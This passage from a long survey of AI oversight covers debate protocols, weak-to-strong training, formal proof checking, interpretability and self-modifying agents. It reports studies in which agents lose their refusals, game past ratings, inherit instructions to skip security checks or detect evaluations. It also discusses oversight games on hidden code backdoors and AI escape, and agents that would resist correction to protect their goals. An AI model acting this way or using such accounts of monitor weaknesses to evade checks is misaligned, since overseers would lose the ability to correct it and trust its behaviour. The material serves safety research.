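The human would therefore be the slowest part of a merged system, so competitors would have a reason to leave the human out, as Gwern Branwen predicted for tools that wait for a person's approval.

The best reply is that steering requires very little information. Jiang gives the example of someone solving a Rubik's cube, who decides only which face to turn next, a few times a second. Practised movements, reflexes and the cube's mechanism determine the rest. A person could likewise direct a great deal of machine activity by choosing its goals. Zheng and Meister imagine a paralysed person telling a robot "Siri: sip beer" and leaving it to work out the movements.

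But if a few words are enough, the person can say them aloud and doesn't need an implant. The arrangement also works only if the machine does what the person meant. Unlike a hand, an AI that can fill in the details of a goal might fill them in badly or pursue something else. The person would have to check its work, and their brain would be as slow as before.

Deferring to the machine is also tempting. Matt Angle has a commercial interest in brain implants because his company, Paradromics, makes them. He accepts a rate of 10 to 50 bits per second for human behaviour, but argues in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* for faster implants because they would let people see and move more naturally. He warns that an "AI copilot" that takes over most of a user's movements reduces the user's agency. Altman thinks ordinary technology already has this effect.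 He counts phones that "control us and tell us what to do when" as the start of the merge, and admits that he found the algorithms behind them hard to resist.

An implant might do more to help the machine predict the person than to help the person predict the machine. Jiang expects better implants to detect the user's emotions, fatigue and intended actions, including some the user then cancels. These signals contain no information about what the AI will do next. If an implant could also stimulate the brain, a misbehaving AI might use it to influence the person who was supposed to stop it.

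### Enlarging the brain

If human thinking is the slow part, people can keep up with AI only by changing how they think. In *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, Kurzweil expects robots the size of red blood cells to enter the brain through its capillaries in the late 2030s and wirelessly connect its top layer to digital neurons elsewhere. In a more radical version, surgeons would replace the brain's parts with artificial ones, a few at a time, while the person stayed alive.

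Making people as intelligent as the machine could help with prediction in a way that implants can't. Yampolskiy's proof concerns a machine more intelligent than any person, so it would not apply if some people were as intelligent as the machine. They might understand its plans well enough to object to them. Everyone else would then have to trust those people, whose actions they couldn't predict either.

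It is also unclear how much of the enlarged mind would be the original person. With a millionfold expansion, the biological brain would supply about a millionth of the computing power. It might still set the enlarged mind's goals, as the cube solver does for their hands, or the rest of the mind might bypass it. The digital neurons would be a powerful AI system, so someone would have to show they were safe before connecting them.

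Supporters can answer that the change would be gradual. A person could live with a small addition for a year and have it removed if they disliked the result. This resembles development in stages, but it has its own weakness, because the person judging the change has already been altered by it. If an addition made someone slightly less concerned about strangers, they might see nothing wrong afterwards, or even think they used to be sentimental. Friends without the addition could notice the difference, but after many more additions they might no longer understand the person well enough to judge.

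### Emulated people who modify themselves

An emulation would not be bound by the speed limit. If a computer ran one a thousand times faster than a living brain, its rate would be 10,000 bits per second instead of 10. Nobody has emulated a human brain. Storage is not the main difficulty, because Zheng and Meister estimate that recording the strength of every connection between neurons would take at most about 50 terabytes, which would fit on a few large hard drives.

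Operators could correct an emulation more easily than a living person, because they could pause it, copy it or restore an earlier version. They would have to act quickly, though, because an emulation running at high speed would, like Vinge's prisoner, think far faster than its jailers. People who knew the original person could roughly predict the emulation's goals, at least until it changed itself. A guarantee would be much harder to get, because the brain did not evolve to be easy to verify.

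The Löbian obstacle prevents an agent from proving in general that a successor's proofs will be reliable. In an argument about this obstacle, researchers imagined an emulated researcher who wants to become superintelligent to save the world. The emulated researcher makes billions of mostly small changes to their own mind, using careful ordinary reasoning to decide which changes are safe.

One side expected this to fail. They thought the researcher would end up with very different values, stop functioning, or realise how much confidence each change required and give up on most of the changes. For a 99% chance of getting through a billion independent changes unharmed, the risk from each must be no more than about 1 in 100 billion. This side knew of no way to be that confident without formal proof.

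The other side replied that people already predict themselves and others fairly well without proofs, and that whoever makes the changes can choose ones that are easy to check. In one example, a robot arm bakes cakes in a box with a button that kills a puppy, and a safety module blocks any plan that might press the button. If the robot proposes replacing a slow sorting routine in its code with a faster one that gives the same results, the module should easily approve it. An emulated researcher could keep to changes like this and try each one on a copy first, although a copy that went wrong might suffer.

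The first side accepted that such checks work on a program whose behaviour someone can follow in detail. But a superintelligence would design further minds, and the researcher would have to trust them because of how they came about, without following how they work.

The number of changes matters less than what they affect. Suppose only a hundred of the billion could alter the researcher's values, and the rest only make the emulation run faster. The risk from each of the hundred could then be as high as 1 in 10,000, a level that careful testing might achieve. But a brain has no labelled part that contains its values, so the researcher might not know which hundred changes those were. Backups would help only if somebody noticed the damage and still wanted to undo it.

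### Starting from human values

Kurzweil writes that AI "is not an alien invasion" and will "reflect our humanity", because it comes from people. The argument is stronger for emulations than for AI in general. An emulated person would already care about other people, to whatever extent the original did, and nobody would have to write a specification of those values. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's observation that some human minds "are nice and wish they were nicer", which suggests that a mind can want to improve its own values. A system trained to maximise a crude score gives its designers much less to start from. Emulations have a smaller advantage over today's language models, because these learned from human writing and can describe human values well, though they may not act on them.

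However, human values don't guarantee safety. Most people have never had the power to do whatever they wanted without others being able to resist, so nobody knows how they would behave if they did. Musk's example of humans confining other primates counts against him, because those humans had human values. People without enhancements might end up in the same position as those primates.

Musk's answer is to spread the technology widely, in what he calls "a sort of democratization of intelligence". If many people with different interests had similar abilities, they could keep each other in check, as people do now. Altman hopes for "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else", but a faster connection to a computer would not make anyone care more about other people. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that even Altman's good outcome would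 mean the end of humanity. That depends on whether merged people would still count as human, but people who didn't want to merge would have reason to worry either way.

### Whether AI arrives first

Kurzweil expects AI to pass human intelligence by 2029, but he doesn't expect the brain robots until the late 2030s. On that timetable, for most of a decade people would have to manage AI smarter than they are with the brains they have now.

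Implants are also behind schedule, while more than a billion people already use AI. According to ElonX, Neuralink projected in its plans for investors that it would have 38 users by the end of 2025 and 117 by the end of 2026. It had 19 by the end of 2025 and had just passed 30 in November 2026. Musk has promised high-volume production, but the head of a rival company told The Debrief that this realistically meant hundreds of implants a year, moving towards the low thousands.

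Some supporters want to hurry because time is short. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* argues that people will struggle to keep their grasp on the world without new technologies, including an "accelerated fusion of man and machine". A slowdown in AI development would give that work more time. AI could also speed up the work by doing much of the neuroscience and engineering. But people would then be letting an AI design devices for their own brains, and they would need to know they could trust it before the merge had made them any better at judging it.

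## Whether a weaker overseer can check a stronger system

Until people can merge with machines, if they ever can, they will have to judge smarter systems with the brains they have. They can do this only if checking work takes less ability than producing it. Developing AI in stages depends on the same condition.

### Where checking is easier than producing

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei gives Sudoku as an example of a task that is much easier to check than to do. A solver may have to try many combinations of digits, but anyone can check the finished grid by confirming that each of its 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains the digits 1 to 9.

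Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of recovering two 1,000-digit prime numbers from their product. A computer can check a proposed answer in a split second, but finding the answer is practically impossible.

An overseer could also have one AI look for faults in another's work, and then judge only the faults it reports. This can be easier than finding the faults unaided. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike said that people miss many of the bugs in a large program but find it much easier to decide whether something is a bug once someone points it out.

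The researcher John Wentworth, among others, thinks such examples are misleading. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. That implies nothing about problems outside NP. It is easy to write a program that halts, but Turing's theorem rules out a general method for telling whether a given program halts.

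An overseer does not have to accept a program just because it might halt. They can send it back and ask for a proof that it halts, or for another program that obviously does. Evidence from the maker can make checking easier. For example, a maker can easily produce a number with exactly two prime factors by multiplying two large primes. Confirming this property from the number alone is hard, but it takes seconds if the maker also supplies the factors.

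For many tasks, though, the maker has no conclusive evidence to give. Software is secure only if no input lets an intruder in, so even a hundred failed break-ins don't prove that it is secure. Reviewers of scientific papers manage because they are allowed to miss some errors, and few would agree to review if one missed error meant disaster. A customer who isn't an expert may not even know which questions to ask.

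An AI that points out a system's faults can help people fix them one at a time. When it stops reporting faults, the overseer still has to decide whether none are left or the AI has missed some. Security testing has the same problem, whereas a finished Sudoku can be checked completely.

### Proofs that people did not have to find

Overseers have had their clearest success in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which people had been unable to settle for more than twenty years. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is at least as hard as any problem in NP. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction.

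In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that some problems in NP are hard to solve. The question had been open since the late 1970s. All these proofs have versions that the proof assistant Lean can check.

Lean checks that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A small program called the kernel does the checking, so people have to trust the kernel but not the AI that found the proof. The kernel rejects any invalid step, even if the AI was careless or nobody could have predicted its approach.

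This worked because mathematicians had already agreed on exact definitions and could state each result before anyone had a proof. The checker also gives an AI immediate and reliable feedback. A failed attempt uses only some computing time, so the AI can try many times.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should and judge matters that the checker does not test, such as whether a proof credits earlier work. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, the outside experts who reviewed the proof, said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that it did not properly credit the earlier human work it relied on.

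The method extends to some software. Language models are making formal verification feasible on a much larger scale, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page. That could matter greatly for programs like the seL4 kernel, whose proof took about 20 person-years.

The proofs of 2026 show that an exact claim can be checked despite a large gap in ability. But Lean can't yet check the claim that a system is safe, because nobody can define harm exactly or describe a general AI's surroundings well enough.

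### Two systems argue before a judge

An overseer could check claims that nobody can formalise by having two AI systems argue against each other. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method, called "debate", in 2018.

1. The first system answers a question and splits the case for its answer into smaller claims.
2. The second system picks a claim that it thinks is false.
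3. The first system splits that claim into smaller ones, and the second picks again.
4. When the disputed claim is small enough, a human judge decides whether it is true.
5. The developers reward the winner and penalise the loser, so that training favours whatever wins debates.

Suppose the question is what a program will output after 1,048,576 steps, and the judge can check only one step. The first debater gives a false output and must also say what state the program was in halfway through. The second debater has run the program too, so it knows whether the error comes before or after that point, and it picks the faulty half. The first debater then has to give the state in the middle of that half, and so on. After 20 rounds, one step is left, and the judge sees that it is wrong. A false output requires at least one false step, so an honest opponent can always find one this way.

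Debates about less tidy subjects could narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes two systems that disagree about a large change to a program. Their dispute narrows to one function, then to one call to a software library, and finally to which version of the library the company uses. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

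The 2018 proposal included a result from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to a polynomial amount of work can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most experts believe PSPACE is far larger than NP, the class of problems for which such a judge can check a "yes" answer by reading a single written proof. So in theory, a debate lets the judge settle much harder questions than a written proof does.

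This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is always right about the final small claim. It also assumes perfect play, which training may not produce.

### When an honest debater can't find the error

Without unlimited computing power, a debater may know that an argument is false but be unable to find the error. Suppose the first debater claims that a huge number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number has factors but doesn't reveal them. The first debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that the factor isn't in it. One of the ten claims must be false. The second debater can't tell which one without factoring the number, which is practically impossible.

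If the second debater guesses, it has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the right range. The first debater can then divide that range into ten, and after five rounds the chance of having guessed right every time is 1 in 100,000. The dishonest side usually wins, even though both debaters know its argument is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and such arguments had emerged in experiments by 2020.

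A 2024 version of debate avoided the problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. That gives up debate's main advantage, that the judge needs to look at only a tiny part of the argument.

In the 2025 version, the second debater no longer has to find the error. The first debater, now called the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The second, called the estimator, gives the probability that each one is true. The prover then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. At the end, the protocol compares the estimator's last probability with a person's judgement. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error, and it gains more if the error was larger.

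In the factoring example, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. Suppose the prover picks a range and says that 10% is too high. Nine times out of ten, the range is empty and the prover gains 0.1. One time in ten, the range contains the factor and the prover loses 0.9. The prover can't locate the factor either, so its average gain is zero. It therefore no longer gains from an argument that hides an error from everyone.

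Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every dishonest prover, some estimator with comparable computing power keeps the prover's average reward low. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator if the prover knows the answers to its own subclaims and its argument is "stable", meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cause only a small doubt about the conclusion.

For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those positive findings would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority, so the argument that it works is fairly stable. An argument with 1,000 steps that must all be right is less stable. If exactly one step is wrong but it could be any of them, a 0.1% doubt about each step could add up to certainty that the argument fails.

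An unstable argument loses on average even if it is correct, so the new version gives up some completeness as a checker to stay sound. Long mathematical proofs are often unstable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and keeping debate for the rest.

The guarantee concerns average rewards over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The theorem shows that a good estimator exists, but the procedure used in the proof can't be run in practice because it needs the true answers, so developers would have to train an estimator another way. The result also relies on people being right about the final claims, which is doubtful for the tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, where human judgement is systematically wrong.

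The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error. Even specialists can miss a flaw in a proof about checking when no computer has verified the proof.

### How often the overseer wins

Theorems about debate don't establish how well an overseer will do against a particular system. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by having language models play four games in which one side acted as the overseer and the other tried to defeat oversight.

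They gave every model Elo ratings, as in chess. If the attacker's rating is *E*<sub>A</sub> and the overseer's is *E*<sub>O</sub>, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>A</sub> − *E*<sub>O</sub>)/400</sup>).

A player rated 400 points below its opponent wins 1 game in 11. Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, gives each model a general rating. Comparing that rating with the model's rating in a game gives an estimate of how an overseer would do against a system 400 points above it in general ability.

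| Game | The overseer's task | As models become more capable | Overseer's estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden enemy in a group by talking and voting | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | Judges improve, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
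| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Overseers improve, attackers hardly change | 9.4% |

Debate's much higher figure is misleading next to the others, because a judge who tosses a coin is right 50% of the time, while an overseer who acts at random in the other three games almost never wins. None of the figures is high enough for a reliable check. The trends are more encouraging, because in three of the games overseers gain more from extra ability than attackers do. Even in Backdoor Code, stronger attackers did better only because more of their flaws worked, and the flaws that worked were no better hidden.

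The estimates already allow for intermediate steps, in which the overseer checks a slightly stronger system and that system checks the next. Whether these steps help depends on the game. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for both sides, and that an overseer and an attacker of equal ability are evenly matched. Against a system 400 points stronger, one direct check succeeds 9% of the time. With an intermediate system halfway between them, each of the two checks succeeds 24% of the time, but both must succeed, which happens only 6% of the time.

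If the game favours overseers by 400 points, a direct check succeeds half the time. With an intermediate system halfway in ability between the overseer and the system being checked, each check succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time. With a third step, the chance that all the checks succeed would fall to 56%. So a staged plan should use checks that favour the overseer even at equal ability, and adding more stages can't make up for a check that favours the attacker.

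The games are a rough guide to real oversight. The attackers misbehaved because the researchers had told them to, and a model that invents a good escape in a story might not be able to carry it out. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, which they may not be. The models date from 2025 or earlier and are much weaker than current ones, so the slopes may have changed.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

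In debate, the overseer judges the stronger system's arguments. Another approach is to train the stronger system on the overseer's imperfect judgements and hope that it learns what the overseer meant rather than copying the overseer's mistakes. This can work because the stronger system has already learned a lot from earlier training, and the judgements may only need to show it which knowledge to use.

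Researchers study this by letting a small language model teach a larger one. They measure success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

The best possible score is the student's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60% and the best possible score is 80%, a student that scores 70% has recovered half the gap.

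*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, which Anthropic published in April 2026, examines whether AI agents could find better ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. The teacher had 0.5 billion weights and the student had 4 billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and the best one recovered 23% of the gap.

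They then gave the problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent started with a different research direction, worked in its own isolated environment, and shared its findings with the others. After five days and 800 total hours of work, the agents had recovered 97% of the gap, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, the human result would correspond to a student score of 64.6%, and the agents' result to 79.4%.

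Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student first on the half of the examples where the teacher was most confident, then on all of them at a lower learning rate, and recovered 68% of the gap. Another compared the teacher's answers with the student's predictions to estimate where the teacher was likely to be wrong, then corrected those answers. It recovered 78%.

The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and have them scored against the correct answers. People supervising a system on tasks they can't do themselves don't have correct answers to score against. They can only use a method that worked on tasks with known answers and hope that it also works on theirs.

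Whether the methods transfer is therefore important, and the results were uneven. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 454* that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The coding figure was still double what the human researchers achieved. A second method worked in mathematics but failed in coding because it relied on judgments that the student model did not yet make about code.

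The researchers also tried the method for correcting the teacher's answers on Claude Sonnet 4.0, a production model. It raised the score by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspect they had not extracted the model's own opinion well enough for the method to use it.

Wen and colleagues report that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took them far less time than coming up with the ideas would have. This is direct evidence that checking can be easier than producing, at least for research with a clear score. They don't expect checking to stay easier if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to check. They suggest that developers also train agents to make their work easy to understand.

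### Agreement over many objectives

All these methods deal with one question at a time, but people want many things from an advanced AI. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025), Aran Nayebi proved a lower bound on how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree, approximately and with high probability, on a list of objectives. The bound grows with both the number of objectives and the number of people and systems involved. It holds even if every participant is perfectly rational and has unlimited computing power.

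Suppose that agreeing on each objective takes at least 1,000 bits and that there are a million unrelated objectives, for a total of at least a billion bits. A person who communicates at 10 bits per second, the rate Zheng and Meister found for most human activities, would need more than three years without a break. A smarter system could not shorten this, because the delay comes from what the person has to tell it.

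The bound applies to the worst case. Real objectives overlap, so an AI that learns people don't want to be poisoned also learns something about how to cook for them. Nayebi takes the result as a reason to agree on a smaller set of priorities instead of trying to specify every human value.

He also argues that checking a limited sample will miss rare but serious failures. If a dangerous situation comes up once in a million cases, 10,000 random checks have only about a 1% chance of including it. An overseer should therefore spend more of its effort on situations where a failure would do the most harm.

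### Reading the system's internal workings

An overseer could learn more by looking inside a system than by judging only its outputs. When a language model processes text, it produces lists of numbers called activations, which represent its intermediate results. Interpretability researchers try to discover what these numbers mean. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly aimed to explain a network completely by breaking it into understandable parts and describing how they work together. If that succeeded, people could examine a model's reasoning much as engineers examine a machine.

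Interpretability has proved difficult. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already given up its ambition to reverse-engineer networks and turned to more practical problems, as Smith described a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

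One reason for the change is that the reasoning models write down as they work, which overseers rely on heavily, is becoming less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

Translating activations into ordinary language has gone better than explaining whole networks. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the rebuilt activation is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the original's information.

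This lets the researchers score descriptions without knowing the right answer in advance. A description can still score well and be false, because the training rewards accurate rebuilding rather than honest explanation, so the researchers used other methods to confirm what they found. In a test where AI agents investigated a model that people had deliberately made misaligned, agents with the descriptions did better than those without.

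The translations have helped with a problem that affects every test of behaviour, which is that a system may act differently when it thinks it is being tested than it would in real use. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

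Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in some of the monitors for its deployed models, but Lindsey does not consider the tools reliable enough to be the main defence. Researchers also build each translator from copies of the model it is meant to read, so they would have to train and test a new one for every successor whose activations had changed.

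## Whether good behaviour survives repeated self-modification

An overseer who finds one version of a system safe must check the next one from scratch, unless good behaviour carries over from each version to its successor. There is a theoretical reason to expect a system to keep its goals when it modifies itself, but also a reason to expect its behaviour to get worse over a series of changes that each looked like an improvement.

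### Why a system might protect its goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their goals from modification. Before changing itself, such a system predicts the results and judges them by its current goals. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave on the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. The agent has good reason to refuse a change that would make it want to burn books, because its future self would then work against what it now wants, but it has no such reason to refuse a change that only makes it better at finding books.

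Omohundro allowed for three cases in which an agent might change its own goals. It might have a strange goal that refers to itself, such as wanting its own stored goal to have the value zero. It might delete parts of a very long goal that it never expects to use. Or it might add a desire for revenge against anyone who harms it, even if taking revenge leaves it worse off, and let others see this to deter them. The last case is the most interesting because the agent's present goals give it a reason to change them.

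Whether the general argument works depends on how an agent evaluates a change to itself. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) studied agents that can, at every step, replace their goals or their rule for choosing actions. In their example, an agent meant to win chess games finds a bug that lets it change its goal to "everything is perfect".

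Suppose the agent has ten games left, gets one point for each win, and expects to win six. If it uses the bug, it will count every game as a full point, but it will have no reason to choose good moves and will win only one. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent that would value this change differently.

| Agent | How it evaluates the change | Value if it changes | Value if it doesn't | Choice |
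|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have afterwards | 10 | 6 | Changes |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming it will play as before | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | By its present goal, predicting how its play will change | 1 | 6 | Refuses |

The hedonistic agent corrupts its own goal on purpose, and the ignorant agent might do so by accident. Omohundro's argument holds only for the realistic agent. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally by its original goal, every later version of it will also choose optimally by that goal.

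The proof covers one self-modification at a time. If a successor would choose worse than the present agent in some situation that might arise, adopting it has a lower expected value under the original goal than carrying on as before. An agent that chooses optimally therefore won't adopt it. Any successor it does adopt must also choose optimally, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's own changes.

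This theorem assumes a perfect optimiser that knows what every change to itself would do. It also covers only changes to the agent. A realistic agent wouldn't rewrite its goal of seeing reports of won games, but it might still tamper with the program that produces the reports.

Even where the theorem applies, a lasting goal helps the overseer only if the designers chose the right goal or made accepting correction part of it. An agent with the wrong goal will otherwise resist its designers' attempts to correct it, for the same reason that it won't corrupt the goal when it modifies itself. An agent designed to update its goal as it learns what people want might even rewrite itself to stop learning.

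Today's self-modifying systems are not much like the realistic agent. They can't reliably predict how a change will affect their later behaviour, and a training rule or a benchmark score usually determines whether a change stays. Whether good behaviour lasts then depends largely on what the score measures.

### How accepted changes can make a system worse

Moser and colleagues constructed a series of updates in which each update raises a system's measured score and lowers its true score. For example, with ten tasks and a time limit, the true score could be the number of tasks the system eventually gets right, and the measured score the number it gets right within the limit. The first version solves all ten tasks but always finishes just after the limit, so its true score is 10 and its measured score is 0.

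Each update makes the system fast at one task and unable to do another.

| Round | Right and in time | Right but too late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

After five rounds, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5. The checker accepts every update because each one improves the measured score. It doesn't detect the lost tasks because the earlier version was already failing them by running out of time. Nobody is trying to fool the checker, and the successors don't refer to it, as those in the impossibility theorems do.

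Moser and colleagues propose keeping the short time limit for routine checks and occasionally testing with a longer one. If the longer limit is enough for the slow answers, a check after round 3 gives a score of 7. The developers can compare this with the first version's score of 10 under the same limit, and go back to that version if they have kept it.

Moser and colleagues leave open how fast a system can drift if whatever proposes the changes adapts to the schedule of longer checks. For example, a program that had learned when those checks took place might make its most damaging changes just after one. The construction works for any fixed limit, so even with longer checks, a system could lose abilities that show up only after the longer limit has passed.

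The example shows that drift is possible, not that it is common, since few real updates would swap one ability for another so neatly. But tests miss much more than slow answers. A benchmark for fixing software bugs doesn't measure whether an agent refuses to write malicious software, so the agent could stop refusing while its score rose. Several groups have looked for such changes in real systems.

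### An agent that rewrites its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known system that edits its own program. The system starts with an archive containing one simple coding agent, which runs on a language model. In each of 80 rounds, an agent from the archive studies its test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The agents gave themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a problem and pick the best.

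The agents' success rate on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than the versions they came from, so some useful changes came through temporary setbacks. The rules for keeping versions and choosing which to modify stayed fixed throughout, as did the language model's weights.

The researchers ran everything in an isolated environment with time limits and monitored the changes to the code. They found no evidence of harmful behaviour, but they did not score each version for safety, so the experiment can't show whether safety rose or fell. They warn that if the benchmarks leave out safety, the process could amplify misaligned behaviour from one generation to the next. Keeping every version at least lets people trace a problem back to the change that introduced it.

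### Agents that lost their caution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found that an agent can lose its safety training even while its language model stays frozen. Their paper, *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured safety in agents that changed their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

In one experiment, a coding agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds solving software problems and writing down strategies that might help later. The researchers then asked it for harmful code, with and without these notes. With the notes, its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor succeeded. Deleting the notes would restore the old behaviour, because the weights had not changed, but the agent would also lose any useful lessons in them.

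An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from past successes. In 40 test cases, Shao and colleagues gave then-leading models records of earlier work in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. More than 60% of the time, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated whatever had earned good ratings before, even though it was now bad for the customer or the business. A customer-service agent, for instance, might offer refunds that nobody had asked for, because customers who got refunds had left good reviews.

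Changes to the weights had similar effects. The researchers trained two small models for 200 steps with Absolute Zero, the method in which a model invents its own problems, and tested their responses to harmful requests every ten steps. The share of safe responses declined gradually over the run, which makes this the clearest case of drift in the study. Another agent learned to use a computer by practising on its own failures. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided fake websites designed to steal passwords, but afterwards it did neither.

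Agents created and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases, and failed to reject malicious external tools nearly 93% of the time. These results are worrying because they show how easily an agent can add something dangerous to itself, but they don't show that its judgement gets worse over time.

A flaw can also outlast the conditions that produced it. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, the design in which one agent improves another and can also change how it does so. Roesner and Kohno added tasks to the benchmark that led the improving agent to write a permanent instruction to skip a standard security check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after more rounds on a clean benchmark. A clean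 benchmark removes such an instruction only if following it lowers the agent's score.

### Monitoring drift as it happens

The improvement process in these experiments included no check for a loss of safety. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried adding one in *SAHOO*. They had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, improve its work on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question answering, with up to 20 cycles per task.

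After each cycle, their program calculated a "goal drift index" from changes in the output's meaning, statistical patterns, structure and vocabulary. Changes in meaning counted most, with a weight of 0.38, and vocabulary least, with 0.12. The program stopped work on a task if the index passed 0.44. It also checked the output against rules for each subject, such as not making up facts.

Quality rose by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, and the model broke no rules in either. In truthful question answering, quality rose by only 3.8%, and the program recorded 170 violations. Just over half were fabrications, and another 28% were cases of overconfidence. The direct check for fabrication was more informative than the drift index, which averaged 0.354 in this subject, well below the limit. An overseer who watched only the index could have missed most of these failures.

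The low index is also less reassuring than it looks, because the program was designed to stop once the index got too high. *SAHOO* gives inconsistent figures for the share of tasks on which the model settled on a stable result, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. Most importantly, the cycles ran separately on each task, so the study tests whether a model can keep revising its work without breaking rules and provides little evidence about a chain of successors in which each version builds the next.

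### Making safety the thing that improves

An overseer can also accept only changes that make the system safer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ReSI*, which changes a model's weights in rounds of three stages each.

1. Automated attackers look for requests that get the model to respond unsafely.
2. An AI research agent uses the successful attacks to design training methods and tries them out on a small scale.
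3. The best methods go on to full training. A fixed checker accepts a new version only if it is safer than the present one and has kept its ability to follow instructions and its willingness to help with harmless requests.

If several versions pass, the safest one becomes the starting point for the next round. The process ended for all four models after one to three accepted rounds, when no new version could pass.

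The researchers then tested the models with an attack method they had not used in training, in which several AI agents adapt their approach over a conversation. The average success rate of these attacks fell from 86.01% to 31.45%. The table also shows each model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

| Model | Accepted rounds | Successful attacks, before → after | Science questions right, before → after |
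|---|---|---|---|
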